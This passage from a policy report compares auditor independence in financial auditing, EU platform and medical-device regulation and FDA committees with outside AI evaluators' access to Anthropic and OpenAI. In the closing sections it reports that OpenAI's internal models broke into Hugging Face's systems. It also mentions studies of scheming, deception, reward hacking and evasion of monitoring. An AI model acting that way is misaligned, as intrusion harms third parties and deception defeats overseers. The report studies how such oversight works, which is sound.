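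All 19 services in the first round found an auditor, although they had only 16 months to complete the audit. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of these auditors already had relationships with the platforms. Smaller firms did the other two audits, with FTI Consulting auditing X and Holistic AI auditing Wikipedia.

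Many of the audits were shallow. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms checked one duty on labelling influencers' paid content. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and varied in how carefully they tested it, but all eight concluded that their platform complied.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes deeper problems with EY's audit of Facebook. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the European Commission was already investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Yet EY reported that the company had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not offer opinions on what the law meant. It therefore used the law's wording as its test and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed, such as 72 hours for a "timely"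 decision on a complaint.

EY inspected documents and computer code for YouTube's video recommendation system, which is the kind of access many AI evaluators would like. It used that access to answer a very narrow question, confirming that the main factors in the recommendations matched YouTube's public description. It declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms.

The auditors had some excuse, because the duties to assess and reduce risks to society were new and nobody had settled what counted as enough. Every first-round report except Wikipedia's still contained some negative conclusions, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article in Compact by KPMG authors. Wikipedia's auditor was one of the small firms, so smaller auditors are not always harsher.

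FTI took a bolder approach at X. It gave conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and it was the only auditor to find that a platform had failed in its duties on risks to society. X may simply have complied less well than other platforms, as Holznagel points out. But FTI also used methods that other auditors could have used, such as readability tests on the terms of service.

X rejected FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired BDO for the second round. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reports that BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions where the Commission is investigating, and that BDO did this in its audit of X. AliExpress was the only other platform of the 19 to change its auditor. X may have had other reasons for the change, but other auditors could reasonably conclude that they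 will lose clients if they criticize them. A ban on selling other services would not have protected FTI, because X could still punish it by giving the next audit to another firm.

### Does access depend on a business relationship?

Premise 4 of the Wall Street argument is that developers give access in return for a commercial relationship. In financial auditing, Congress removed much of that relationship by banning consulting work, which left little more than the audit fee. Companies and auditors complained to GAO mainly about fees, choice of auditor and staff. Companies had not been giving auditors access in return for consulting, so the ban gave them no reason to withdraw it. This counts against the claim that access always requires wider business ties.

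Listed companies still pay for their audits, so this case is not evidence of what would happen if clients stopped paying altogether. Auditors' access also depends on how much a company loses by going without an audit. A listed company would risk its listing, while an AI developer that refused an audit in Illinois would face only a capped penalty, and might prefer to pay it if it thought an audit would endanger valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring audits in government contracts, which would make refusal more expensive for developers that want to sell to the government.

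The case of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows both the power and limits of legal access. German law entitles auditors to inspect a company's books and to demand the explanations and evidence they need. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years while the company claimed to hold large sums in Asian bank accounts. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether the money was there.

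In June 2020 EY refused to approve Wirecard's latest accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. EY had the same legal rights throughout, but using them exposed the fraud only once EY insisted on better evidence. CUHK Business School lists EY in Germany among the large auditors that authorities have severely sanctioned in recent years, and notes that clients do not always leave after such a scandal.

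Even a careful auditor can miss a fraud if managers hide it well enough. BDO made this defence after more than $10 billion of hidden debt came to light at an American supplier whose accounts it had approved six months earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures*. AI auditors would face the same difficulty if a developer withheld test results or concealed a model it used only internally. Of the assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose, only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider it not yet feasible.

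## Conflict and approval rules that reduced the number of medical reviewers

When hundreds of small auditors left the market after 2002, other firms had room for their clients. Medical regulators had less spare capacity to draw on. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for the firms that certify medical devices, and three months before the rules were due to apply, only 11 firms had qualified. The EU has since let many old certificates run until 2027 or 2028. In the United States, a 2007 law limited the use of expert advisers with ties to drug companies, and five years later up to 24% of the seats on some advisory committees were empty. Independence rules were probably a minor cause of Europe's shortage. They may have contributed more to the US vacancies, but nobody has measured by how much.

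### How Europe certifies medical devices

Before a manufacturer can sell a pacemaker in the EU, a notified body must certify it. Notified bodies are organisations, mostly commercial firms, that national authorities designate to check medium-risk and high-risk devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, as a listed company does with its auditor.

Two scandals discredited the old system. A French company, PIP, made breast implants from industrial silicone, although its notified body had approved medical-grade silicone. Journalists at the BMJ and elsewhere then invented a hip implant to show how a substandard product could pass the checks. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of its device rules describes large differences between notified bodies in how closely they examined clinical evidence and whether they made unannounced inspections. A manufacturer could presumably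 look for a lenient body.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) tightened the requirements in several ways:

- A person who reviews devices needs a relevant degree and four years' experience with healthcare products or in related work. Two of those years must involve the design, manufacture, testing or use of the technology under review, or the science behind it.
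- A notified body may not advise a manufacturer on the devices it is assessing. Staff who used to work for a client, or advised it on devices, may not assess that client for three years.
- National authorities no longer decide alone which bodies qualify. Experts from the Commission and other countries join the assessment, and every existing body had to apply again.
- Manufacturers must supply more clinical evidence, which the bodies then have to examine.

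The Regulation nearly meets the third degree of financial independence, the ban on other business, but falls short of the fourth because the manufacturer still chooses the reviewing body.

### The fall to 11 bodies and the backlog

*Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* puts the number of notified bodies for medical devices in 2013 at 75. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that closer scrutiny after the hip implant story cut the number to 58 over several years, and that 11 had qualified under the new Regulation by February 2020. The drop from 58 to 11 overstates the immediate loss, because bodies with the old designation could keep issuing certificates under the old law until the Regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

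The number of bodies then recovered, but applications grew much faster at first. The table's year-end counts of bodies come from the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the bodies' trade association. Its running totals come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) and are for September in 2021 and October in later years.

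| Year | Designated bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 |
| 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

The gap between the last two columns only approximates the backlog. Applications include requests to change existing certificates and requests that manufacturers later withdrew, and one application can lead to several certificates. Nearly half of the certificates issued by February 2026 were not first-time certificates.

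Even so, the backlog was serious. In late 2022, BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* reported that more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules would expire by the end of 2024. Notified bodies had issued only about 1,500 new ones in the previous year. They then sped up a great deal, but issued only about 8,500 between October 2022 and October 2024, about half the number due to expire.

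The EU therefore extended the deadlines in March 2023, to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for medium-risk ones. Manufacturers generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 to qualify for the extension. Applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June that year, the largest increase between surveys.

Certification is still slow. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of February 2026, 62% of bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality management system. When they also certified a product, 51% took 13 to 18 months and another 41% took longer. These times exclude the wait for a signed contract, which was more than two months for about a third of applications.

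Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. A lack of resources accounted for only 30 of the 524 reasons that bodies gave for refusing applications. That figure probably understates the shortage, because it leaves out manufacturers that bodies were too busy to take on and turned away before they applied.

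There is no good count of the devices that patients lost access to. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says that some devices, such as innovative and niche ones, have become less available. A study by the consultancy EY found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product range, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. But some of the dropped products may have been duplicates that patients did not need, or products that companies could not show to be safe, which the Regulation was meant to remove.

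### How much of the shortage came from independence rules?

The timing suggests that independence rules were not the main cause. The number of bodies fell from 75 to 58 before the Regulation, when authorities were examining the quality of the bodies' work more closely. The earlier law, from 1993, already barred bodies from making or supplying the devices they inspected and from tying staff pay to the results. The new conflict rules were stricter, but they were not a sudden change like the ban on consulting for American auditors. British bodies also lost their EU status at the start of 2021 because of Brexit.

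The approval process, called designation, is a better explanation, because every reviewing body had to pass a new, slow assessment at about the same time. Regulators were also short of expertise. According to EU rules from 2013 (EUR-Lex), the authorities that designate the bodies may lack the product knowledge to judge their work. The European Commission blames a "fragmented and lengthy designation process" for reducing capacity. In October 2025, another 12 applicants were still waiting for designation.

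The number of bodies recovered from 11 to 52 while the conflict rules stayed in force, so most of the early shortage cannot have come from firms being unable to meet them. The Commission's proposed reforms would end the five-year limit on certificates, so that bodies would no longer have to recertify every device, and would put some products into lower risk classes. They would also strengthen oversight of the bodies. The Commission evidently thinks the reviewers have too much work, and does not see their independence as the main obstacle.

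The number of bodies is also a poor measure of how much work they can do. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose by 44%, while the number of certificates issued per year rose almost fivefold. Part of that increase came from earlier applications, since one from 2022 might not have led to a certificate until 2024. The work is concentrated in a few bodies. At the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 designated members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates, and 33 had issued fewer than 300. Losing one of the two largest to a failed conflict test could have reduced capacity more than losing several small ones.

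### Waivers and empty seats at the FDA

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review every application to sell a new drug. For difficult decisions, the agency may also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

Drug companies often hire the same experts as consultants or pay for their research. The danger of this became widely known in February 2005, after a committee voted on two painkillers that could cause heart attacks. It voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The New York Times then reported that ten of the 32 members had consulted for makers of such drugs and had voted 9 to 1 in favour of each. Without those ten, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx.

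In 2007, Congress changed the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA advisory committees. Williams's report for Congress, *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (2009), says the change followed negative publicity about how the FDA handled conflicts. According to the FDA, the law barred members from a meeting if its outcome could affect their own or their immediate family's finances. The agency could waive the ban if the committee needed someone's "essential expertise", but the law capped waivers and required the permitted rate to fall by a quarter over five years. Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012) puts that rate at 11.5% for the 2012 fiscal year.

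Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports vacancy rates of up to 24% that year, and senior FDA officials said strict conflict rules had hurt recruitment. Congress removed the cap in 2012, partly because of concern that vacancies might slow drug approvals.

It is hard to tell how many of the vacancies the cap caused. The cap applied to waivers for particular meetings and did not bar the FDA from appointing anyone. An expert with ties to one company could have held a seat and missed only the meetings that affected that company. The cap could still have discouraged appointments, since there is little point in recruiting a cancer specialist who will miss most of the meetings on cancer drugs. But RPM Report's *Conflict Over Conflicts*, published while Congress was still considering loosening the rules, reports that the FDA had already reduced its vacancies, though by less than it wanted.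 Recruiting harder therefore seems to have helped even with the cap in place. Before 2007, according to GAO, the agency had relied on methods such as official notices, brochures and word of mouth.

The FDA can still grant waivers, now under general federal ethics law, if it decides that the need for a person's services outweighs the potential conflict. It must publish its reasons, and each year it reports to Congress on vacancies and how many nominees are willing to serve. It issued six waivers for a three-day meeting of its cancer committee to reconsider approvals of three immunotherapies. In April 2025 it announced that it would bar employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members where the law allowed. This affected few votes on drugs, because industry representatives on the drug committees do not vote.

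Committees usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who may belong to advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these conflicts than to scientists' conflicts.

Without a full committee, the agency can also appoint temporary members for a single meeting or skip the meeting. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA consulted its committees less often from 2010 to 2021. The cap is unlikely to be the main reason, since most of that period came after the cap ended.

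### Did members with company ties vote differently?

Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of participants stepped aside. For the 76 meetings about particular products, the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members. This usually made the margin less favourable to the drug but never changed the majority.

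The Bextra and Vioxx votes took place just after the study period, so reversals can happen but seem to be rare. The recount has two weaknesses. It assumes that the other members would have voted the same way if their conflicted colleagues had not joined the discussion, and it does not replace those colleagues.

Pham-Kanter (2014) compared the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011 by the type of ties they had. Members with no ties had a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63% for members whose only ties were to that company, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board but not on a competitor's. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

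The two studies are consistent. If three members of a twelve-person committee have ties only to the company and each votes in its favour 63% of the time instead of 52%, they add an average of 0.33 votes for it, which would matter only in a very close vote.

Experts with ties to several companies did not favour the company under review, though they presumably know the field just as well as those with ties to that company alone. This suggests that loyalty to one company explains at least part of the difference. Knowledge of the drug may also play a role, since someone who helped run its trials might have good reasons to vote for it, and arthritis specialists might have valued Vioxx even if no company had ever paid them. The finding supports limiting how much of an AI evaluator's income can come from a single developer, but gives less reason to object to an evaluator that works for many developers.

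### Are the best experts the most conflicted?

Opponents of strict conflict rules often argue that companies hire the best people, so banning ties excludes the experts regulators most need. Some evidence from the FDA supports this. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy hired by the agency to study its committees, reported in 2007 that members with higher expertise ratings were more likely to have received conflict-of-interest waivers. The firm was unsure whether the FDA could find equally qualified people without conflicts.

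But a committee can do its job without having the most distinguished experts in every seat. Suppose 100 people could judge a drug competently, and 60 of them, including 15 of the best 20, have ties to its maker. A ban on people with ties still leaves 40 candidates for 12 seats. If only 15 people understand a rare disease and 11 of them have ties, the same ban leaves four candidates. The argument against a ban is therefore much stronger in narrow fields, where a waiver for a specific person is more suitable than a general exemption.

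In Europe, the Regulation requires reviewers to have practical experience with the technology, and manufacturers are an obvious place to get it. One notified body interviewed for *Navigating Medical Device Certification* said that "all notified bodies are fishing in the same pond", along with consultancies and manufacturers. Another interviewee, a health authority, called the market for skilled workers "already scarce".

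The three-year rule makes this less of a problem because a notified body can hire an engineer from one manufacturer and immediately assign her to competitors' devices, as long as she has not worked for those competitors too. Under the same rule for AI evaluators, Larkfield's lead scientist could not assess her former employer for three years but could test its rivals' models, unless her shares created a separate conflict. Competition for staff would remain, since a notified body has to offer pay and conditions that attract people from industry. Looser conflict rules would do little about this, because it depends on money and training.

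### When the rule comes before the reviewers

Manufacturers could not sell medical devices in Europe without a certificate, so the shortage of notified bodies left them waiting in a queue, and the EU then postponed the deadline. The FDA did not have to consult a committee on most drugs, so its shortage of committee members led to empty seats, temporary members and possibly fewer meetings. A compulsory AI audit would be more like the European case. If too few auditors qualified in time, regulators would have to delay the deadline, lower the standard or punish developers for lacking an audit they could not buy.

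Europe's extension of the deadlines probably did more than any other measure to prevent shortages. It worked partly because manufacturers had to apply for review to get the extra years, so they could not use the time to put off applying. The staggered dates also let certifying bodies deal with the riskiest devices first. But the extension reduced safety, because devices certified under the discredited system can stay on sale until 2027 or 2028.

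Plans to increase capacity took effect more slowly. EU and national officials published a list of measures in 2022, but *Medical device regulatory challenges in the UK are affecting innovation* reports that several of the most important were still pending a year later. Rules on notified bodies' quotations and timelines will not apply until February 2027, according to *Annex VII* (2026), a timeline from BSI, one of the largest notified bodies.

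The EU could have avoided much of the trouble by tying the deadline to the number of approved bodies instead of a calendar date. It could, for example, have kept the old certificates valid until the new bodies could issue a set number each year. Manufacturers would then have had less certainty about dates, and those who preferred the old rules would have had a reason to slow the approval of new bodies. Illinois has chosen a fixed date for its first AI audits.

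## Whether access to AI labs depends on who pays the evaluator

METR refuses money from AI companies, yet since October 2026 six of its staff have worked inside Anthropic with access close to that of employees. This is a clear exception to premise 4 of the Wall Street argument, that developers give access in return for a commercial relationship. But Anthropic lets METR in by choice and can remove evidence from its reports, so METR still depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Payment may still help evaluators who lack METR's reputation get access.

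### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical evaluator, wants to know whether a developer's AI agents disobey instructions while doing the company's own work. Larkfield's conclusions will depend on what the developer lets it use.

- Through the public interface, Larkfield can give a released model similar tasks and watch what it does. It cannot test unreleased models, and it learns nothing about how the company supervises its agents.
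- Through a private interface, it can test a model before release. Some developers also show the model's step-by-step reasoning or supply a version without the usual safety restrictions, which helps Larkfield judge what the model could do if those restrictions failed.
- With internal documents and interviews, it can check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence. It has to trust that the developer has left nothing important out.
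- With training records, it can check whether training rewarded disobedience.
- Working inside the company, it can study what the agents actually did and whether the monitoring systems work as the developer describes. It can also follow up on surprises as they arise.

Charnock and colleagues say that most outside evaluations have tested models through an interface, and argue that this makes it hard to judge a developer's internal safeguards. Apollo Research likewise thinks that tests of a finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model and the reward signals used to train it.

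Investigators working on site may still lack access that remote testers have. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly use the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

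### No money, but free tokens

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its income comes from donations and a small amount of paid advisory work for the European AI Office. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. It cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR therefore satisfies the ban on client money in the fifth degree of financial independence, but it does not satisfy the fourth degree because developers still choose whether to work with it.

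Developers give METR "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads or writes, and developers charge customers by the token. Gyges argues that METR's free tokens would be worth many millions of dollars if METR could sell them, so its finances are not independent of the companies.

How serious this is depends on what the tokens are for. An evaluator that uses free tokens to test the developer's model is like a food inspector who does not pay for the sample. If the evaluator also uses them to write its software or run unrelated research, the developer is covering costs the evaluator would otherwise pay. A rule could allow free tokens for testing the developer's model and make evaluators pay for other uses, but someone would have to check how evaluators used the tokens.

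### How METR's access grew

METR's access to Anthropic increased during 2026 while its payment policy stayed the same. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. Around the same time, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved.

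Other work that year was much more limited. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of interface access. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides which information falls into them.

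Payment cannot explain this growth, because METR received none at any stage. Public commitments are a more likely cause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House accord that month. By then, incidents like the one at Hugging Face had given outsiders a reason to ask what the companies' internal models were doing.

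METR got the extra access despite having criticized Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. A staff survey used in the argument provided little evidence about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence from its own tests.

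### The November assessment and its redactions

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic so far, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

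METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. As a result, readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could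 not discuss.

The redactions mattered because much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation. If it had been unambiguous, METR's summary would have been an adequate substitute for most purposes. Outside experts could not see the evidence, so any who would have interpreted it differently from METR could not say so.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that evaluators cannot simply verify companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring it. Cotra wanted the evidence made public because safety standards cannot develop from judgments that outsiders cannot examine. Outsiders would still need that evidence to check the judgment of a financially independent evaluator, even though independence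 makes the judgment more credible.

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much control a developer has. On 20 October, METR published another review of Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written under older terms. The reviewers had worked only from an internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it redacted nothing. The November assessment had better terms but far more redactions, probably because METR had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

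The private material gave METR information that was missing from the public documents. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

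This mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR thus publicly questioned one of Anthropic's main safety judgments while depending on the company for access. This was not a severe test of METR's independence, though, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have welcomed news that its models were improving twice as fast.

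### OpenAI's four agreements

In November 2026 OpenAI announced pilot assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for all four on matters such as on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

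The assignments vary widely, and Apollo Research has one of the broadest. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training makes models more likely to undermine the company's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and earlier versions, training data, monitoring systems and contact with researchers.

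Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will cover monitoring systems.

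Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of their findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish information that rests on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

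Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning about a model. Apollo could publish this if it found the warning and the team's response in OpenAI's records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, a step OpenAI calls attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it might be hard to describe what OpenAI refused to confirm without revealing it. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistaken remark, but it also gives the company control over testimony that may have no written record.

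NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers consider the programme far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz also thinks it falls short, but welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them.

METR's experience with Anthropic and OpenAI helps test premise 4. METR refuses payment from both companies, but Anthropic has given it access similar to that of internal risk teams, while OpenAI has mostly limited it to one training run. Something other than payment must explain the difference, such as how much each company trusts outsiders or worries about losing secrets.

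### Can these cases show what causes access?

The table compares what is known about each evaluator's payment with the access it received or agreed to in 2026. "Unconfirmed" means the evaluator may or may not have been paid.

| Evaluator and developer | Payment | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | None | One person for three weeks, part of the monitoring systems |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | None to METR, Redwood unconfirmed | Six days on one incident, without use of the model involved |
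| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, published September | None | Ten business days through an interface, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | None, but free tokens | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, internal data and about 15 interviews |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October | None | Six people with access similar to that of internal risk teams |
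| METR at OpenAI, announced November | None | Records and earlier model versions from one large training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November | Unconfirmed | Six people for four months, selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November | Unconfirmed | Six weeks on site, internal alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November | Unconfirmed | Model internals and training runs |

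Six of the nine rows involve METR, whose payment policy never changed. Even one of these cases can show that payment is not necessary for deep access, but estimating how much payment helps would require comparing METR with evaluators who were clearly paid.

Even with more payment data, the comparison would be weak. METR chose to refuse payment, and developers may have chosen to work with it because of its expertise and long record. A lesser-known evaluator that refused payment might get no access. The table also omits evaluators that were denied access, and those cases would show most clearly whether unpaid applicants are at a disadvantage. If Apollo's broad assignment turned out to be paid work, that would fit premise 4, but Apollo's several earlier joint studies with OpenAI could also explain the assignment.

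Older evidence supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said it gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early versions and the final release candidates. It had worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. Access to unreleased models evidently did not require a commercial contract, but OpenAI had selected all of these organisations.

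A better test would compare paid and unpaid evaluators at the same company. This may become possible at Anthropic, which also works with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, whose role is paid. Researchers could record how long each evaluator waited for access, how many requests the company refused and how much evidence it redacted. The evaluators would need to do similar work, because a company may have good reason to protect training data more strictly than customer service records.

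### Why payment might open doors, and why refusing it might too

A developer that admits an evaluator has to set up accounts and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear losing intellectual property or having embarrassing problems uncovered. Payment from the developer could help an evaluator overcome this reluctance. A manager who has spent $2 million on an assessment will want something useful from it and is more likely to chase engineers who haven't replied to the evaluator's emails. The fee can also pay for secure offices and for staff who know the developer's systems.

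A developer that pays its evaluator has some power over it. If Larkfield leaks a secret, the developer can stop hiring it. That power may make the developer more willing to share secrets, but it also gives Larkfield a reason to write a lenient report.

Much of this trust does not depend on a fee. An unpaid agreement can include the same duty of confidentiality and penalties for breaking it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. The developer benefits from these precautions whether or not it pays for them.

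Refusing payment may even help an evaluator gain access, because its approval is then worth more to the developer. Anthropic says it admits outside evaluators because it wants the public to be able to hold it accountable but cannot publish everything relevant. Evaluators can instead see the private evidence and report their conclusions, but this works only if the public believes them.

A simple calculation shows how much payment could matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 70% belief that a model is safe. She expects any competent evaluator to approve a safe model 95% of the time. Let *q* be the chance that the evaluator approves an unsafe one. After an approval, her belief that the model is safe should be

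0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × *q*).

Someone might think a paid evaluator would approve an unsafe model 60% of the time and an unpaid evaluator only 20% of the time. Approval from the paid evaluator would then raise her confidence that the model is safe to 79%, while approval from the unpaid one would raise it to 92%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much more the public trusts unpaid evaluators of AI.

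The example also suggests which developers would invite an unpaid evaluator. A developer confident that its model is safe has a 95% chance of approval whether or not the evaluator is paid, so it should prefer the unpaid evaluator's verdict, which is more convincing. A developer that suspects its model is unsafe would reduce its chance of approval from 60% to 20% by choosing an unpaid evaluator. If access is voluntary, the companies that need scrutiny least may therefore give evaluators the most access.

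Public attention could weaken this effect. If readers notice which developers refuse unpaid evaluators, they may take the refusal as a bad sign, which gives even a nervous developer some reason to grant access. Altman's promise soon after Amodei's fits this pattern, as he may have worried about how silence would look. OpenAI later offered narrower terms, which suggests that a developer can respond to such pressure with a limited programme, especially if most people cannot tell one kind of access from another.

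Both mechanisms may operate at once. A developer that wants help finding faults may prefer to hire a specialist whose findings stay mostly inside the company, while one that wants to reassure the public has more to gain from an evaluator it does not pay. Goodfire's role at OpenAI roughly matches the first purpose, and METR's the second. If so, a ban on paying evaluators would mostly threaten the private help, unless the developer could buy it separately from someone who did not also report to the public.

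### Dependence on permission

The main objection to relying on METR's example is that an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission. METR has long acknowledged this, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to give it access among the things that would determine how much auditing it did. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know they can be thrown out if they "don't play nice". Bak-Coleman makes a related criticism of AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, which he says cannot deal with how the hope of future access influences current work.

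This influence could be as strong as that of a fee. METR exists to study the most advanced AI systems, and the companies that own them can decide what it sees. Losing access to Anthropic would not directly reduce METR's income, but it might make its work less interesting to donors and to the researchers it wants to hire.

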